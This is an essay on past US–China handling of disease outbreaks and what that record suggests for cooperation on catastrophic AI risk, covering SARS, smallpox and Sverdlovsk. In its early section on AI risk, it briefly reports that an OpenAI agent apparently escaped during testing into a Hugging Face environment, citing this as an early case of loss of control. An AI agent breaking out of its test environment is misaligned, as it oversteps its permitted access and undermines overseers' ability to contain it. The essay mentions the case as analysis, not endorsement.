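# What disease outbreaks show about US–China cooperation on catastrophic AI risk

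## Does a shared danger make rival powers cooperate?

The United States and China have faced several disease outbreaks that crossed, or threatened to cross, national borders. In some, their governments shared data, staff and laboratories; in others, they withheld virus samples and accused each other of causing the disease. This record is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Whether anyone will use such a channel in an emergency depends on whether a shared threat makes rival powers act together.

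COVID-19 suggests that a shared danger does not necessarily make rival powers cooperate. By late 2023 the disease had killed at least 1.4 million people in China and 1.1 million in the United States, and was on course to cost the United States alone about $14 trillion, according to Think Global Health (2023), a publication of the Council on Foreign Relations. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met and agreed to open working-group consultations in ten areas, but pandemics were not among them. Twenty years earlier, after the much smaller epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), the United States had entered a multiyear partnership with China's Ministry of Health.

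The larger shared disaster produced less cooperation than the smaller one. Outbreaks are useful for studying why, because the same two rivals face a shared danger and records show, often to the day, who told whom, who sent virus samples and who let foreign experts in. But there are only a handful of cases, and leaders, trade and military tension all changed between one outbreak and the next, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment.

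### Outbreaks and AI: the terms

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, depends on governments to report outbreaks and cannot punish a government that stays silent. A notification is a government's formal report of a dangerous event to WHO or to another government. Under the binding International Health Regulations, most countries have agreed to notify WHO within 24 hours of determining that a potential health event of international significance exists, according to *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*.

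Influenza has a permanent global network (GISRS), in which laboratories coordinated by WHO exchange flu viruses and choose the strains for vaccines. Laboratories can share a pathogen as a physical sample, such as a swab or a vial of grown virus, or as a sequence, which is a text file of its genetic code. Someone has to pack, license and ship a sample, whereas a sequence can be sent abroad in seconds. Scientists can design a diagnostic test from a sequence, but they need the virus itself for much of the work of testing whether existing vaccines and drugs still stop it. A government can therefore appear open by publishing the sequence while withholding the sample.

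Catastrophic AI risk is the danger that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of a pandemic or a war. Large-scale misuse is the form most like disease. Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, warns in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that terrorist organizations could use AI to build novel bioweapons or paralyze critical infrastructure in either country. Loss of control means an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. In a small early example, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites that incident as a reason for the two governments to keep talking.

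Theft of model weights is less clearly a shared danger. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the model without the restrictions its developer placed around it. Both countries have a problem if a criminal group steals them, but a government that steals them from a company in the other country may well see the theft as a gain.

### The decision to report

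Joint action against an outbreak usually begins with one government telling others something it would rather keep to itself. Four quantities capture most of the choice. L is the loss that follows a report: travel bans, lost trade, blame. B is the help that a report brings. The chance that outsiders discover a concealed outbreak is p, and C is the extra penalty if they do. A government reports if

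L − B < p(L + C).

The left side is the net loss from reporting. The right side is the expected loss from staying silent. With probability p, the truth comes out and leads to both the bans and a penalty for hiding it. We start with L = 10, B = 2 and C = 5, then change one thing at a time.

| Situation | Net cost of reporting | Expected cost of concealing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery fairly unlikely (p = 0.4) | 8 | 6 | Conceal |
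| Discovery more likely (p = 0.6) | 8 | 9 | Report |
| Discovery fairly unlikely (p = 0.4), but milder bans (L = 6) | 4 | 4.4 | Report |

The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of any real outbreak, but they show that some ways of changing a government's mind are stronger than others. In the top row, the government conceals. Raising the help from 2 to anything above 4 is enough to make it report. To get the same result from punishment alone, C has to rise from 5 to more than 10. Help is certain to follow a report, but the penalty comes only if someone discovers the concealment, so a threat is weaker where concealment is easy.

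The rule leaves out several reasons why officials do or don't report outbreaks. Sometimes they report because they think it is their duty, or because they always have. Sometimes they don't report because nobody yet knows what the patients have. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (2026), field epidemiologists across the region described practical obstacles: too few staff, too little diagnostic capacity, and bureaucratic barriers below the national level. The rule also treats a government as a single actor, but a local official may hide an outbreak from the capital.

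Its core has a published basis in the work of Anup Malani, a law professor, and Ramanan Laxminarayan, an economist. Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, model a game between a country where disease may break out, its trading partners, and WHO. The country decides how hard to look for outbreaks and, if it finds one, whether to report. A report brings medical help from WHO and, at the same moment, sanctions from the trading partners. The country reports if

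S ≤ [p₁(0) − p₁(c)] y.

Here S is the harm the sanctions do to the country, p₁(0) is the chance that the outbreak becomes an epidemic without help, p₁(c) is the chance with an amount of help c, and y is the number of the country's own people an epidemic would kill. The sanctions must harm the country no more than the help benefits it. The right side of this inequality corresponds to B.

Money for surveillance does not make a country report an outbreak, because the country decides whether to report only after surveillance has detected one. Sanctions also tend to be too heavy, because trading partners weigh their own lost trade against their own risk of infection and ignore the equal loss to the country that reported. WHO controls the rewards and the trading partners control the sanctions, and they cannot coordinate.

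This basic model contains neither p nor C, since sanctions follow only a report. Malani and Laxminarayan later let partners act on suspicion or rumor, and find that sanctions imposed before any report encourage reporting, because a country already under sanctions has less to lose by admitting an outbreak. They also find that better diagnostic tests can discourage reporting, because a more convincing report draws heavier sanctions. In the 2011 version of the model, *Incentives for reporting infectious disease outbreaks*, informal surveillance, meaning news from outside official channels, helps publicize outbreaks and is less likely to discourage disclosure. This fits *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*, which reports an association between both and shorter delays in outbreak reporting.

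The political scientist Catherine Worsnop argues in *Provoking Barriers* (2017) that nobody would believe a promise by trading partners not to impose barriers. Once an outbreak is public, each government faces its own frightened voters, and no earlier promise binds it. States that foresee this have a reason to hide outbreaks. Worsnop tested the idea in *Concealing Disease* (2019), using data on how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, and found that unwillingness to report, not just inability, caused delays.

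African governments' incentives to report meningitis changed twice. In 1988, after an outbreak at the Hajj, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated, which gave governments reason to fear that reporting cases would single out their travelers. In 1996, WHO formed a group to supply subsidized vaccine to countries that could document an epidemic. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) compared reports from 54 countries across the two changes. Relative to the earlier trend, about 5 percent of countries a year stopped reporting any cases after the first change, and about 6 percent more reported each year after the second. Measles reports, which neither change affected, showed no similar shifts.

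Their most telling result is that reporting fell most outside the "meningitis belt," a group of 21 countries with a long history of epidemics. Nobody would have believed a belt country that suddenly claimed to have no cases, but its neighbors outside the belt could stay silent and be believed. The rule predicts this silence when p is low. Laxminarayan and his coauthors caution that data of this kind cannot prove causation, and WHO improved its reporting methods at about the time the vaccine scheme began.

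### What happened to countries that reported

On November 25, 2021, South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases announced a new COVID-19 variant. Laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong detected it at the same time, and WHO named it Omicron a day later. Within days, dozens of countries had banned travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, protested in *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (2021) that the bans were "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing." WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, agreed, describing South Africa and Botswana as "being penalized by others for doing the right thing" (UN Geneva, *COVID-19*, 2021).

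The bans made little sense as protection. By the time the African Union (2021) called for their repeal, 37 countries had recorded 635 Omicron cases, 143 of them in the United Kingdom. Yet most bans applied only to South Africa and its neighbors, some of which had no known cases. The bans also made it harder for the region's scientists to get the reagents they needed to study the variant. Under the rule, L was large and B was, if anything, negative. The African Union warned that such treatment would discourage governments from sharing information in future.

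South Africa reported the variant despite the risk of a penalty. Part of the reason may be that Botswana and Hong Kong had also detected it, so it would almost certainly have become known anyway. But South African scientists also routinely sequenced the virus and published their findings, and probably no one weighed the penalty against the chance of being found out. The episode shows that countries can be penalized for reporting, but not that the penalty always deters them.

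The penalty still exists. Uganda confirmed an Ebola outbreak on May 15, 2026. The United States soon barred non-citizens who had been in Uganda, South Sudan or the Democratic Republic of Congo in the previous 21 days, and on June 1 it pressed European governments to restrict travel too, according to The Straits Times' *US urges Ebola travel bans amid World Cup* (2026). The European Commission saw no evidence for extra border measures. Uganda then had nineteen confirmed cases and no wider community spread, and Tedros, in allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026), asked governments to reconsider because the country was reporting openly. The United States had also pledged more than $200 million to the affected countries, so it was responsible for a large part of both L and B.

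By October the outbreak had killed more than 4,000 people in central Africa. Think Global Health's *Could Economic Incentives Encourage Faster Outbreak Reporting?* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay countries soon after they report an outbreak. It would pay a fixed sum as soon as WHO declares an international emergency, without a long assessment of damages. Poorer countries would receive more, and high-income states, including the United States, would receive nothing. The fund is a sensible way to raise B, the benefit of reporting, for Uganda. It would probably do little for China, where reporting mainly brings lost trade and blame on a scale that no such fund could cover.

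### Four explanations

The rule sets out what a government weighs, but doesn't explain why the weights differ so much between outbreaks. The simplest explanation is that when a disease seriously threatens both populations, both governments see that they would benefit from acting together. Another is that the state of their relationship determines whether they cooperate, because reporting an outbreak to a friendly government brings less blame than reporting it to a hostile one. Tsinghua CISS similarly worries that strategic competition could overshadow the AI talks.

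Others hold that cooperation depends on institutions and working contacts that the two sides built beforehand, because officials who already share laboratories and telephone numbers can help sooner and notice sooner that something is wrong. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, similarly read the September 2026 summit's emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized," according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

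The remaining explanation is that leaders cooperate when it serves them politically at home. Think Global Health leaned toward this explanation in its account of the 2023 summit. Xi had staked his reputation on a COVID-19 response that ended in disaster, so he had reason to avoid the subject. In Washington, the link between the virus and China was so politicized that the Biden administration preferred to work on health security with more like-minded countries.

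## Smallpox, Sverdlovsk and germ-warfare accusations, 1952–1994

The United States and the People's Republic of China had no diplomatic relations for most of the Cold War, and Beijing joined WHO only in 1972, so the early record of how rival powers deal with disease is largely American and Soviet. Within three decades, Moscow promoted a false charge that American aircraft were spreading plague, worked with Washington to wipe out smallpox, and hid an anthrax accident even from its own doctors.

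### Germ-warfare accusations in Korea

On February 22, 1952, during the Korean War, North Korea's foreign minister accused the United States of dropping insects carrying plague and cholera from aircraft. China's main newspaper, People's Daily, printed the story the same day with photographs. Two weeks later Premier Zhou Enlai claimed that 448 aircraft had dropped infected insects over northeast China on at least 68 occasions. *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* (Leitenberg 2016) reports that the Soviet media gave a quarter of their coverage to the accusations from mid-March to mid-April.

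WHO and the Red Cross repeatedly offered to investigate on the spot. China and North Korea refused, and instead hosted two groups that Soviet-controlled organizations had assembled. One of them, led by the British scientist Joseph Needham, published a 669-page report endorsing the charges. The group did no fieldwork and took its hosts' evidence on faith, as Needham acknowledged to reporters.

The United States could not easily clear itself because its biological weapons policy and the state of its arsenal were secret. Its policy since 1950 had been to use such weapons only in retaliation. The only biological agent it had during the war was wheat rust, which attacks crops, and its first agent against people was not ready until late 1954.

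The strongest evidence that the charges were false came from the accusers' side, in twelve Soviet documents that Leitenberg and the historian Kathryn Weathersby published in 1998. In one, dated May 2, 1953, two months after Stalin's death, the Soviet leadership told Mao that it had been misled and that "the accusations against the Americans were fictitious." Others describe how Soviet personnel in North Korea helped fabricate evidence.

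Critics object that nobody has seen the originals. Truthout's *Suppressing US War Crimes* points out that the texts were supposedly hand copies, which an unknown person passed to a Japanese journalist. This objection was fair in 1998 but is weaker now. In 2010 a Russian state archive published the full text of one of the twelve documents, a telegram from Mao to Stalin, and in 2016 records from another archive corroborated three more. The letter of May 2 is not among those four, although three former Soviet officials privately vouched for the whole set. Leitenberg also accepts that the documents came out of a power struggle in which Stalin's security chief, Lavrenty Beria, used the affair against his rivals.

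Wu Zhili, who ran the health division of the Chinese forces in Korea, had no part in that struggle. In a memoir that a Chinese journal published in 2013, after his death, he recalls that soldiers reported insects in the snow in January 1952. His laboratory found no dangerous bacteria on them, and he could find nobody with a suspicious illness. The Party's Central Committee cabled that the enemy had not waged biological warfare, but that the army could still use the alarm to improve health work. When Wu took his doubts to the Chinese commander, Peng Dehuai, Peng called him an American agent but kept him in his job and put him to work on the campaign. An assistant later spent five days fetching two tubes of plague bacteria from the Chinese city of Shenyang so that they would have some to show.

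Leitenberg leaves open whether Mao, Zhou, the generals or Stalin began the deception. Whoever it was, the accusers had no outbreak to hide, but independent investigators could only have weakened their accusation, so they had no use for WHO's offer.

### Smallpox: rivals with the same enemy

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to WHO's annual assembly that the world eradicate smallpox, whose most common form killed about a third of the people who caught it. Moscow had never before sent a delegation to the assembly. Zhdanov offered 25 million doses of vaccine a year, freeze-dried so that they would keep in hot countries without refrigeration.

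The American delegation showed little interest. According to the historian Erez Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010), Washington was already backing a WHO campaign against malaria in which the Russians had no role, and it saw smallpox eradication as a Soviet project. WHO adopted the goal in 1959 but gave it one medical officer in Geneva, four field staff and at most $200,000 a year.

By 1965 American politics had changed. The malaria campaign was failing, the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer nations, and President Lyndon Johnson wanted an inexpensive, uncontroversial way to show goodwill. He promised American help to end smallpox by 1975. WHO began an intensified campaign in 1967, when smallpox was still killing about two million people a year. Donald Henderson, an epidemiologist from the US Communicable Disease Center (CDC), moved to Geneva to lead the campaign.

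| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine given directly to affected countries, 1958–1979 | 190 million doses | 1.4 billion doses |
| Vaccine given through WHO, 1967–1984 | 2.4 million doses | 298 million doses |
| Laboratory analyzing field specimens | CDC, Atlanta | Research Institute for Viral Preparations, Moscow |
| Gain at home | No more spending of $15–20 million a year on smallpox control | No more of the hundreds of cases a year arriving from abroad |
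| Gain abroad | A better image during the Vietnam War | Credit for a Soviet idea and a Soviet method |

The Soviet Union supplied most of the roughly two billion doses, and the United States supplied much of the money. It gave $25 million directly and was also the largest donor to WHO's budget. *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts total American spending at $32 million, or about two years of savings at the country's earlier rate of domestic spending on smallpox. Most of the more than 150,000 health workers who gave the vaccinations came from the affected countries.

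Specialists settled most disputes privately. The Soviet government had wanted a Russian in charge, but one of its health officials, Dmitry Venediktov, told Henderson that it had looked into his background and would support him. When some Soviet vaccine proved ineffective, Henderson raised the problem in private and his counterparts dealt with it. He later remembered the partnership as almost free of trouble, but Manela, who worked through WHO's files, found it more fragile.

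Soviet diplomats could also reach countries hostile to the United States. Henderson told the American broadcaster VOA (2009) that Somalia was hiding cases and that his team learned of them from the Russian embassy. In terms of the reporting rule, the two rivals together raised p, the chance of discovery, for a third government.

The last natural case occurred in October 1977. An international commission certified eradication in December 1979, and WHO's assembly declared it in May 1980.

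CSIS attributes the success to WHO's role as go-between, a goal that served both powers' interests, and experts who could work at some distance from politics. Manela adds that WHO could take credit that neither power would have given the other. But the campaign also required unusually little disclosure of secrets, which deserves as much weight. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home by 1936 and the United States by mid-century, so neither had an outbreak of its own to report. The vaccine was based on a discovery from 1796. Neither power had to open a military laboratory, and the most embarrassing disclosure, about the faulty vaccine, was made only in private.

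The partnership also did not create trust beyond the eradication campaign. The Russian virologist Lev Sandakhchiev recalls in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks* that laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta supported the campaign while each country suspected the other of studying smallpox for use as a weapon.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, eight months before the smallpox certificate, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax, a bacterial disease of grazing animals. People usually catch it through the skin, more rarely by eating infected meat or inhaling spores, and they do not pass it to one another. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. After the story reached the Western press in early 1980, US agencies claimed that the outbreak began with an accident or release at a research facility. They suspected Compound 19, a military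 microbiology site in the city.

The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development of such weapons. Admitting a leak would have invited the charge of breaking a treaty, so L, the loss from reporting, was far larger than for an ordinary outbreak. The military did not tell local health authorities what had happened, although they might have saved more lives if they had known, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. Officials burned uninspected meat at checkpoints and police shot stray dogs, which did nothing for people who had already inhaled spores. The city also vaccinated about 80 percent of the 59,000 people eligible, but it started only in mid-April.

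In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented the meat story in the United States, reporting 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal and 17 of the skin, and 64 deaths. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and several colleagues found it plausible but short of evidence. Meselson had been asking for years to take independent scientists to the city, but he got there only in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. A month earlier a newspaper had quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause." Yeltsin gave no details, and the chairman of his committee on biological disarmament then expressed doubt.

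In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) located the source without any records from the facility. Because the KGB had confiscated the hospital files, the researchers rebuilt the list of victims from gravestones, notes on 42 autopsies, surviving hospital lists, interviews with relatives and a government list of 68 dead that officials had used to compensate families. They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

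The investigators knew both the home and workplace of 66 patients, including people who died and people who survived. They mapped each patient's probable daytime location in the first week of April. Fifty-seven of these locations were in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more patients worked outside the strip but lived in it.

Five army reservists helped to date the release. They neither lived nor worked in that part of the city, but they had attended daytime classes at a base beside Compound 19. The classes began on Monday, April 2, and the first patient fell ill on April 4, so the spores must have escaped in between. Sheep and cattle also died of anthrax in six villages along the same line as the strip, up to 50 km away.

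The city's airport had logged the wind every three hours, and an American archive held the data. Between the start of the classes and the first illness, the wind blew along the line of victims only on April 2, from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2 percent of readings showed wind from that direction. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the spores had escaped on April 2.

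They also estimated how many. Roughly 2 percent of the workers in a ceramics workshop 2.8 km downwind had died. If half of all people die after inhaling 8,000 spores, and susceptibility varies among people as it does among monkeys, a dose of only nine spores would kill 2 percent. Someone doing light work breathes about 0.03 cubic meters of air a minute, so nine spores correspond to

9 ÷ 0.03 = 300 spore-minutes per cubic meter.

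A standard model of plume spread gives that value at the workshop if the source released about four billion spores. Other assumptions about the lethal dose give a release 150 times larger. The estimated weight is therefore very uncertain, ranging from a few milligrams to nearly a gram, but it is tiny even at the upper end.

One objection was that a leak should have caused far more cases beside the compound than farther away. The researchers answered that a cloud widens as it travels. They calculated that between 0.3 and 3 km the dose along the cloud's center falls by a factor of 40, but the total dose across its width falls only by a factor of 4. They could not explain why nobody under 24 fell ill, or what had caused the release. According to later accounts, summarized in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026), the release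 happened because workers removed a clogged exhaust filter and did not replace it.

The case for a leak is very strong. Tainted meat would not have sickened people along a line that matched one day's wind, and autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. But attribution, the judgment of what caused an event and who is responsible, took fifteen years and was not possible until a new government let outsiders in. Needham's commission had also been invited, but it relied on its hosts for evidence. Meselson's team questioned families and checked their accounts against weather data that Moscow did not control.

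### The 1977 flu

An influenza pandemic two years before Sverdlovsk probably also began with a laboratory or a vaccine trial, yet it caused no diplomatic crisis. Chinese laboratories isolated an H1N1 virus in May or June 1977, and the Soviet Union reported it to WHO that December, according to *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences*. H1N1 had disappeared from humans in 1957, so people under about 25 had no immunity and made up nearly all the patients. The new virus was almost identical to strains from 1950. Flu viruses change constantly as they spread, so this one had most likely been stored in a freezer rather than circulating unnoticed since then.

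*A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic* (Burke and Schleunes, 2024) links the 1977 return of H1N1 flu to an American scare. In early 1976 a swine H1N1 virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and Washington launched a national vaccine program. Chinese or Soviet scientists may then have thawed an old strain to make their own vaccine. The New York Times (2026) reported that a group including the virologist Joel Wertheim had compared seven viral outbreaks and found mutations typical of laboratory growth only in the 1977 virus, not in the one that causes COVID-19. The finding supports the vaccine theory but doesn't show which country was responsible, and such studies rest on a small sample of the viruses that existed.

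Several things kept the matter quiet. The illness was generally mild, nobody could say whether the virus had come from China or the Soviet Union, and virologists from both countries denied an accident. Dhawan and colleagues write that Western scientists also avoided discussing the possibility because they wanted to encourage collaboration with their Cold War counterparts. This protected a working relationship, but the laboratory explanation became widely accepted only around 2009, far too late to prompt a joint review of how countries handled old flu strains.

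### The 1979 agreements

The United States and China had been building medical contacts of their own. After China joined WHO, its health ministry invited Western doctors to see its rural clinics. The visitors came home impressed, though the historian Mary Brazelton notes in *Viral Reflections* that their hosts had chosen the sites carefully.

The United States and China established diplomatic relations in January 1979. The first agreement they signed afterward covered science and technology, and a protocol under it that June extended cooperation to medicine and public health. The science agreement needed periodic renewal, which later became contentious. *The Rise and Fall of the US-China Health Relationship* (2021) traces three decades of joint epidemiological research to the science agreement, as well as American influence on China's center for disease control. American and Chinese health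 officials now had a standing arrangement before they faced any emergency together, whereas the smallpox partners had come together to attack one disease.

Better relations softened the accusation in private but did not end it. Huang Kecheng, the Chinese army's wartime chief of staff, asked Wu Zhili, probably in 1986, to tell the army's historians that the Americans had not used germ weapons in Korea. Huang said that relations were "not bad" and that it would be inappropriate to keep raising the matter. Wu was afraid to say this and told the historians only that the evidence was insufficient. An official Chinese history of the war, published in 1988, repeated the accusation.

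## SARS and the duty to report outbreaks, 2002–2007

SARS, a pneumonia caused by a coronavirus, killed about one in ten of the people who caught it. Chinese officials hid much of the outbreak for months. Yet cooperation on disease between the United States and China grew faster in the years after SARS than at any time since the 1979 agreements.

### From Guangdong to Beijing

The first known patient fell ill on November 16, 2002, in Foshan, a city in the southern province of Guangdong. Similar cases appeared in other Guangdong cities, and doctors grew alarmed as hospital staff who treated the patients became severely ill. In January 2003 the province and the health ministry in Beijing sent experts to investigate. Their report went to the provincial health bureau on January 27, marked "top secret," so only the most senior health officials could open it. None of them was available for three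 days. The bureau then sent a bulletin to hospitals, but most of the staff were away for Chinese New Year. The political scientist Yanzhong Huang gives this account in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004).

China's state-secrets rules made every outbreak of infectious disease secret until the health ministry announced it, and a doctor or journalist who disclosed one earlier risked punishment. Guangdong officials told American auditors that only the ministry could share such information abroad, according to GAO's *Asian SARS Outbreak Challenged International and National Responses* (2004), a report for Congress. Neither Hong Kong, which borders the province, nor WHO knew of the January report.

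Ordinary people heard about the outbreak anyway. On February 8, text messages about a "deadly flu" began to circulate in Guangzhou, the provincial capital. Two days later, WHO's Beijing office received an email about a disease that had supposedly killed more than 100 people. The same day, an American doctor asked ProMED, an email list for outbreak news, about a rumor from a teachers' chat room that Guangzhou's hospitals had closed and people were dying (Cunnion 2003, *Pneumonia*).

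On February 11 Guangdong officials held a press conference, and the ministry reported 300 cases and 5 deaths to WHO, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003). Three days later WHO's *Acute respiratory syndrome* (2003) relayed the ministry's assurance that the outbreak was coming under control.

On February 21 a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, already ill. He infected at least 12 guests and visitors on his floor, and within days some of them had started outbreaks in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto, according to WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003). WHO issued a global alert on March 12 and a stronger one on March 15.

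By then the disease had reached Beijing, where the national legislature was meeting to install a new government. Health officials told hospital leaders about the disease and forbade them to publicize it. The army ran 16 of the capital's 175 hospitals and did not pass its case numbers to the civilian authorities. On April 3 the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, announced that Beijing had seen 12 cases and three deaths.

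Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon and Party member, knew this was false. Colleagues at one military hospital had told him that it alone had admitted 60 SARS patients, seven of whom had died. He wrote to two television stations, but neither used the story. He then gave a signed statement to Time (2003), which published it on April 8. A vice minister responded the next day that the whole city had 22 cases and insisted that "the numbers I report are correct," according to the Hoover Institution.

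The China analyst James Mulvenon writes in *The Crucible of Tragedy* that when WHO inspectors visited on April 15, doctors at the hospital Jiang had named reportedly hid 40 patients in a hotel on its grounds. Two days later the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body, warned officials against covering up cases. On April 20 the ministry admitted about 340 cases in Beijing, more than ten times its earlier figure. The leadership dismissed Zhang and Beijing's mayor, Meng Xuenong, the same day, and by the end of May it had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials.

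SARS was over by July 2003. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases* (2015) lists 8,096 cases and 774 deaths worldwide. Mainland China had 5,327 cases and 349 deaths, Hong Kong had 1,755 cases and 299 deaths, and the United States had 27 cases and no deaths. More than a fifth of all patients were health workers. GAO estimated that SARS cost Asian economies $11 billion to $18 billion.

### How the concealment failed

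Hitoshi Oshitani, a WHO epidemiologist, told Time that health ministry officials "still thought they could cover up" and expected the disease to disappear within weeks. In terms of the reporting rule, they underestimated p, the chance of discovery. Several kinds of outsiders proved them wrong, though some were more useful than others.

WHO's earliest signs of the outbreak came from the internet, but at first they led to little. Since 1997 WHO had used a Canadian program, GPHIN, that searched more than 950 news feeds and discussion groups for signs of disease. In late November 2002 it picked up reports of a flu outbreak in China. WHO asked the Chinese authorities about the reports on December 5 and 11. On December 12 the authorities replied in detail that Chinese laboratories had examined 23 flu viruses, all but one of them an ordinary type B, and that the number of cases was normal for the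 season.

Heymann and Rodier, who both worked for WHO, describe this reply as reassuring in *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS* (2004). Investigators later concluded that Guangdong had probably had two outbreaks at once, one of flu and one of SARS, whose first cases were few and scattered. The reply may therefore have been honest. The search program had detected that people were ill, but WHO asked about the wrong disease. The February rumors were more effective because they came from people in Guangzhou who described deaths and an epidemic. They were also badly exaggerated, which gave the authorities a reason to publish a real figure.

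The outbreaks in Hong Kong and Vietnam made concealment harder still, because Chinese secrecy law did not apply there. Specimens from patients there went to a network of 13 laboratories in nine countries, which WHO modeled on its influenza network, and within a month the network had identified the new coronavirus. Chinese military researchers had found the virus several weeks before WHO's network proved that it was the cause. But their superiors told them to defer to China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), whose chief virologist had examined two samples and concluded that a bacterium was the cause. Because of secrecy, China did not get credit for the discovery.

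On April 2 WHO advised against non-essential travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong. That day China let a WHO team go to Guangdong after more than a week's wait in Beijing. The political scientist Deborah Seligsohn, in *The Key Role of Multilateral Coordination in the U.S.-China Health Relationship*, thinks the warning probably prompted China's decision. Malani and Laxminarayan's model predicts that early sanctions will have this effect. But Guangdong's outbreak was already under control when the team arrived, and the minister gave his false figure for Beijing the day after the warning.

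The Beijing cases came to light only because Jiang exposed them. Most of the missing patients he described were in military wards, where no search program or foreign inspector could count them. The leaders had accepted that the truth would come out, but they still punished people for spreading it. The army reportedly put Jiang under surveillance and barred him from speaking to journalists without permission, and police investigated 107 cases of people spreading SARS "rumors" by phone or online.

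Sources disagree about how much the national government knew. Seligsohn writes that Guangdong officials hid the outbreak from Beijing, which at first knew nothing. But according to the Institute of Medicine account, the ministry's own experts were in Guangzhou by January 20, which is hard to reconcile with complete ignorance. In Beijing, though, both the city government and the army withheld figures from the ministry. Beijing Review's *The Hot Zone* (2013) quotes Zeng, a Chinese expert who lectured the leadership that April, as saying that they had the true total for Guangdong but not for Beijing. So the ministry probably knew early that there was an outbreak but not how large it had become in Beijing. Foreign officials who telephoned the ministry in early April could have received a false number from someone who believed it.

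### American help during and after SARS

In March 2003 the US ambassador urged Chinese officials to report cases more openly and to let WHO and American experts into southern China. Most American help then went through WHO. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (US CDC) supplied about two-thirds of the 115 specialists whom WHO's outbreak network sent to Asia. After April 20, about 40 US CDC staff worked in WHO's Beijing office. They entered China on United Nations papers instead of American official passports. Seligsohn argues that the Chinese government found it easier to accept help from an international body than directly from the United States.

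Earlier contacts had not brought faster access. US CDC had signed its first formal agreement on flu surveillance with a Chinese institute in 1989, and one of its flu specialists was on the first WHO team in February 2003, but the team still had to wait for access. The contacts mattered more once China's leadership decided to open up, because people on both sides knew how to work together.

Helping was also easier for the United States because it had few cases and no deaths, so no American politician had to explain a disaster or find someone to blame. A senior US CDC official told GAO that the agency might not have been able to send so many people if the United States had had many cases of its own. SARS is therefore good evidence that one power will help when the other is in trouble, but weaker evidence of what happens when both are in trouble.

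After the outbreak the two governments made the arrangement permanent. The director of US CDC, Julie Gerberding, visited Beijing in 2003, and the US health secretary, Tommy Thompson, went in October. US CDC opened a country office in Beijing the same year, though Washington later cut it back. Jodi Xu Klein of the South China Morning Post reports in *US increasingly excludes China from coronavirus research projects* that Thompson's department helped train thousands of Chinese public health workers and build a surveillance system of hundreds of laboratories and hospitals. CDC's *China* describes American support for a Chinese program that trains field epidemiologists, who go to outbreak sites to find out who is ill and how the disease is spreading.

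Americans also influenced the design of China CDC. The Chinese government created the agency in 2002 but had barely begun to build a national system when SARS struck. Before that, local epidemic-prevention stations had often not shared their data. Specialists from Shanghai compared the American, European, Russian, Japanese and Singaporean systems, and China chose the American model for its strength in epidemiology and laboratory science. The government spent $850 million on the reorganization, according to Bouey (2020), in *China's Health System Reform and Global Health Strategy*.

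China also built an online system through which hospitals could report cases of 39 diseases, and a special procedure for pneumonia of unknown cause. This addressed a weakness that SARS had exposed, because information no longer had to pass through one office after another. But the system still depended on doctors to enter the cases, and in 2009, according to one study that Bouey cites, they failed to report 29 percent of the pneumonia cases that met the criteria.

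China CDC was modeled on US CDC but lacked some of its powers. US CDC can quarantine patients and distribute federal money to local health departments. China CDC can only advise the national health authorities and cannot announce an outbreak, and local governments pay for its local branches. The reform gave China better epidemiologists, but officials with other priorities kept the power to publish what the epidemiologists found.

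Seligsohn calls the years after SARS a golden period. A senior Bush administration official told her, "The presumption was that the Chinese were good actors." China's new leaders, Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao, had domestic reasons to welcome cooperation, because the SARS cover-up had embarrassed the government and both men had staked their standing on greater openness. In the following years, China CDC promptly reported human cases of H5N1 bird flu, but the agricultural authorities were much slower to find and share infected birds.

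### The 2005 Regulations, step by step

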